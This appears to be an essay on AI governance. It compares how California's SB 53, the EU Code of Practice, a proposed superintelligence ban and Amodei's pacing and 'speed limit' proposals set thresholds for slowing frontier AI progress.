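California's Senate Bill 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This threshold measures the computation used in training, not a model's capabilities or the rate of progress. The law defines catastrophic risk largely by its consequences: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving certain dangerous uses or behaviours of a model. Large developers must also assess risks from their internal use of models and regularly send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, but must explain why and keep the full versions for five years.

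The law also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under it. But Anthropic handles the law's requirements in compliance documents separate from the policy that contains its rate threshold, and OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has no tier for self-improvement. The companies' thresholds for accelerating research may therefore remain largely voluntary, even in California.

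The European Union's Code of Practice, whose risk tiers are levels, also calls for an estimate of when a company expects its models to exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. The company has to consider both how far its models are from exceeding that tier and how fast they are improving, much as it would when setting a safety margin in months. Signatories report to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator gets some of the information that the public lacks.

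### Proposals for new laws

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. *Reason* reported in November, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and also systems with certain "precursor" traits. Those traits work as level-based thresholds because a system would be banned for having them, however quickly it acquired them. The magazine objects that the ban would cover existing AI. Such false alarms are a common problem with early-warning thresholds, and they matter more when they trigger a ban than when they trigger extra testing.

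The bill would also pause advanced AI development, regardless of AI's capability level or rate of progress. Casar has since called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. This would prohibit a process, so it isn't necessarily a level-based or rate-based threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide how much of the process AI must perform before the ban applies. AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic, so a ban on any AI contribution would stop ordinary work there. If the ban covered only research done without people, it might not apply until progress had already accelerated dramatically.

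TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* describes a confidential draft proposal from Anthropic under which the government could block models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. These figures match California's. This kind of test suits weapons better than AI research, where the danger is mostly indirect.

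In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slowing the rate at which capabilities advance so that protections could keep up. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) objected that nobody knew what this "pacing" would mean or how to enforce it. On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) partly answered this objection with five principles for a federal law covering companies at or near the frontier.

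| Measure | What sets it off | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | computation used in training; size of possible harm | neither |
| EU Code of Practice | risk tiers defined by capability | level, with a forecast of timing |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | superintelligence or "precursor" traits | level |
| Casar's narrower ban | AI building better AI | neither, unless its definition adds one |
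| Amodei: risk assessments | starting to train a frontier model or use it internally | neither |
| Amodei: testing and auditing | developing a frontier model | neither |
| Amodei: embedded evaluators | being a frontier company | neither |
| Amodei: speed limit | a significantly more capable model | level, leading to a limit on speed |
| Amodei: pacing the frontier | capability without matching gains in safety | level |

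None of these measures uses a multiple of past progress as its trigger, not even the proposals from the head of the company that had just met such a threshold. That may be wise, because baselines and causes are often disputed, and a court can more easily establish when a company finished training a model than whether its progress had doubled.

Under Amodei's proposals, government testers or licensed auditors could block a model's release or training. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes this as a call for federal training pauses, although Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. His proposals are compatible with that rejection if the blocks apply only to models that lack adequate safeguards. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that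 Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas. Amodei also thinks compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits.

The speed limit is the most original proposal. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but that Anthropic has adopted only 14 for now. A wait like this slows progress more as generations get shorter. The table assumes that no work on the next model can begin during the wait:

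| Time to build a generation without a wait | With 14 days | With 60 days | With 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 194 days (8% longer) | 240 days (33% longer) | 270 days (50% longer) |
| 30 days | 44 days (47% longer) | 90 days (3 times as long) | 120 days (4 times as long) |

The rule can therefore restrain an acceleration without measuring its rate. An inspector would need only the date when training finished and a record of what the company then used the model for. The real delay would be shorter than in the table, since researchers could keep working with the previous model and use the new one for safety research, which sometimes overlaps with capabilities research.

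In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and optimistically assumes that a runaway process would take six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would add at most 12 weeks, compared with about 12 to 18 months if each wait were as long as Amodei recommends for the law. This is a strong case for the longer wait, though even 90 days would limit only how often a new model can help build its successor, not how much more capable the successor is.
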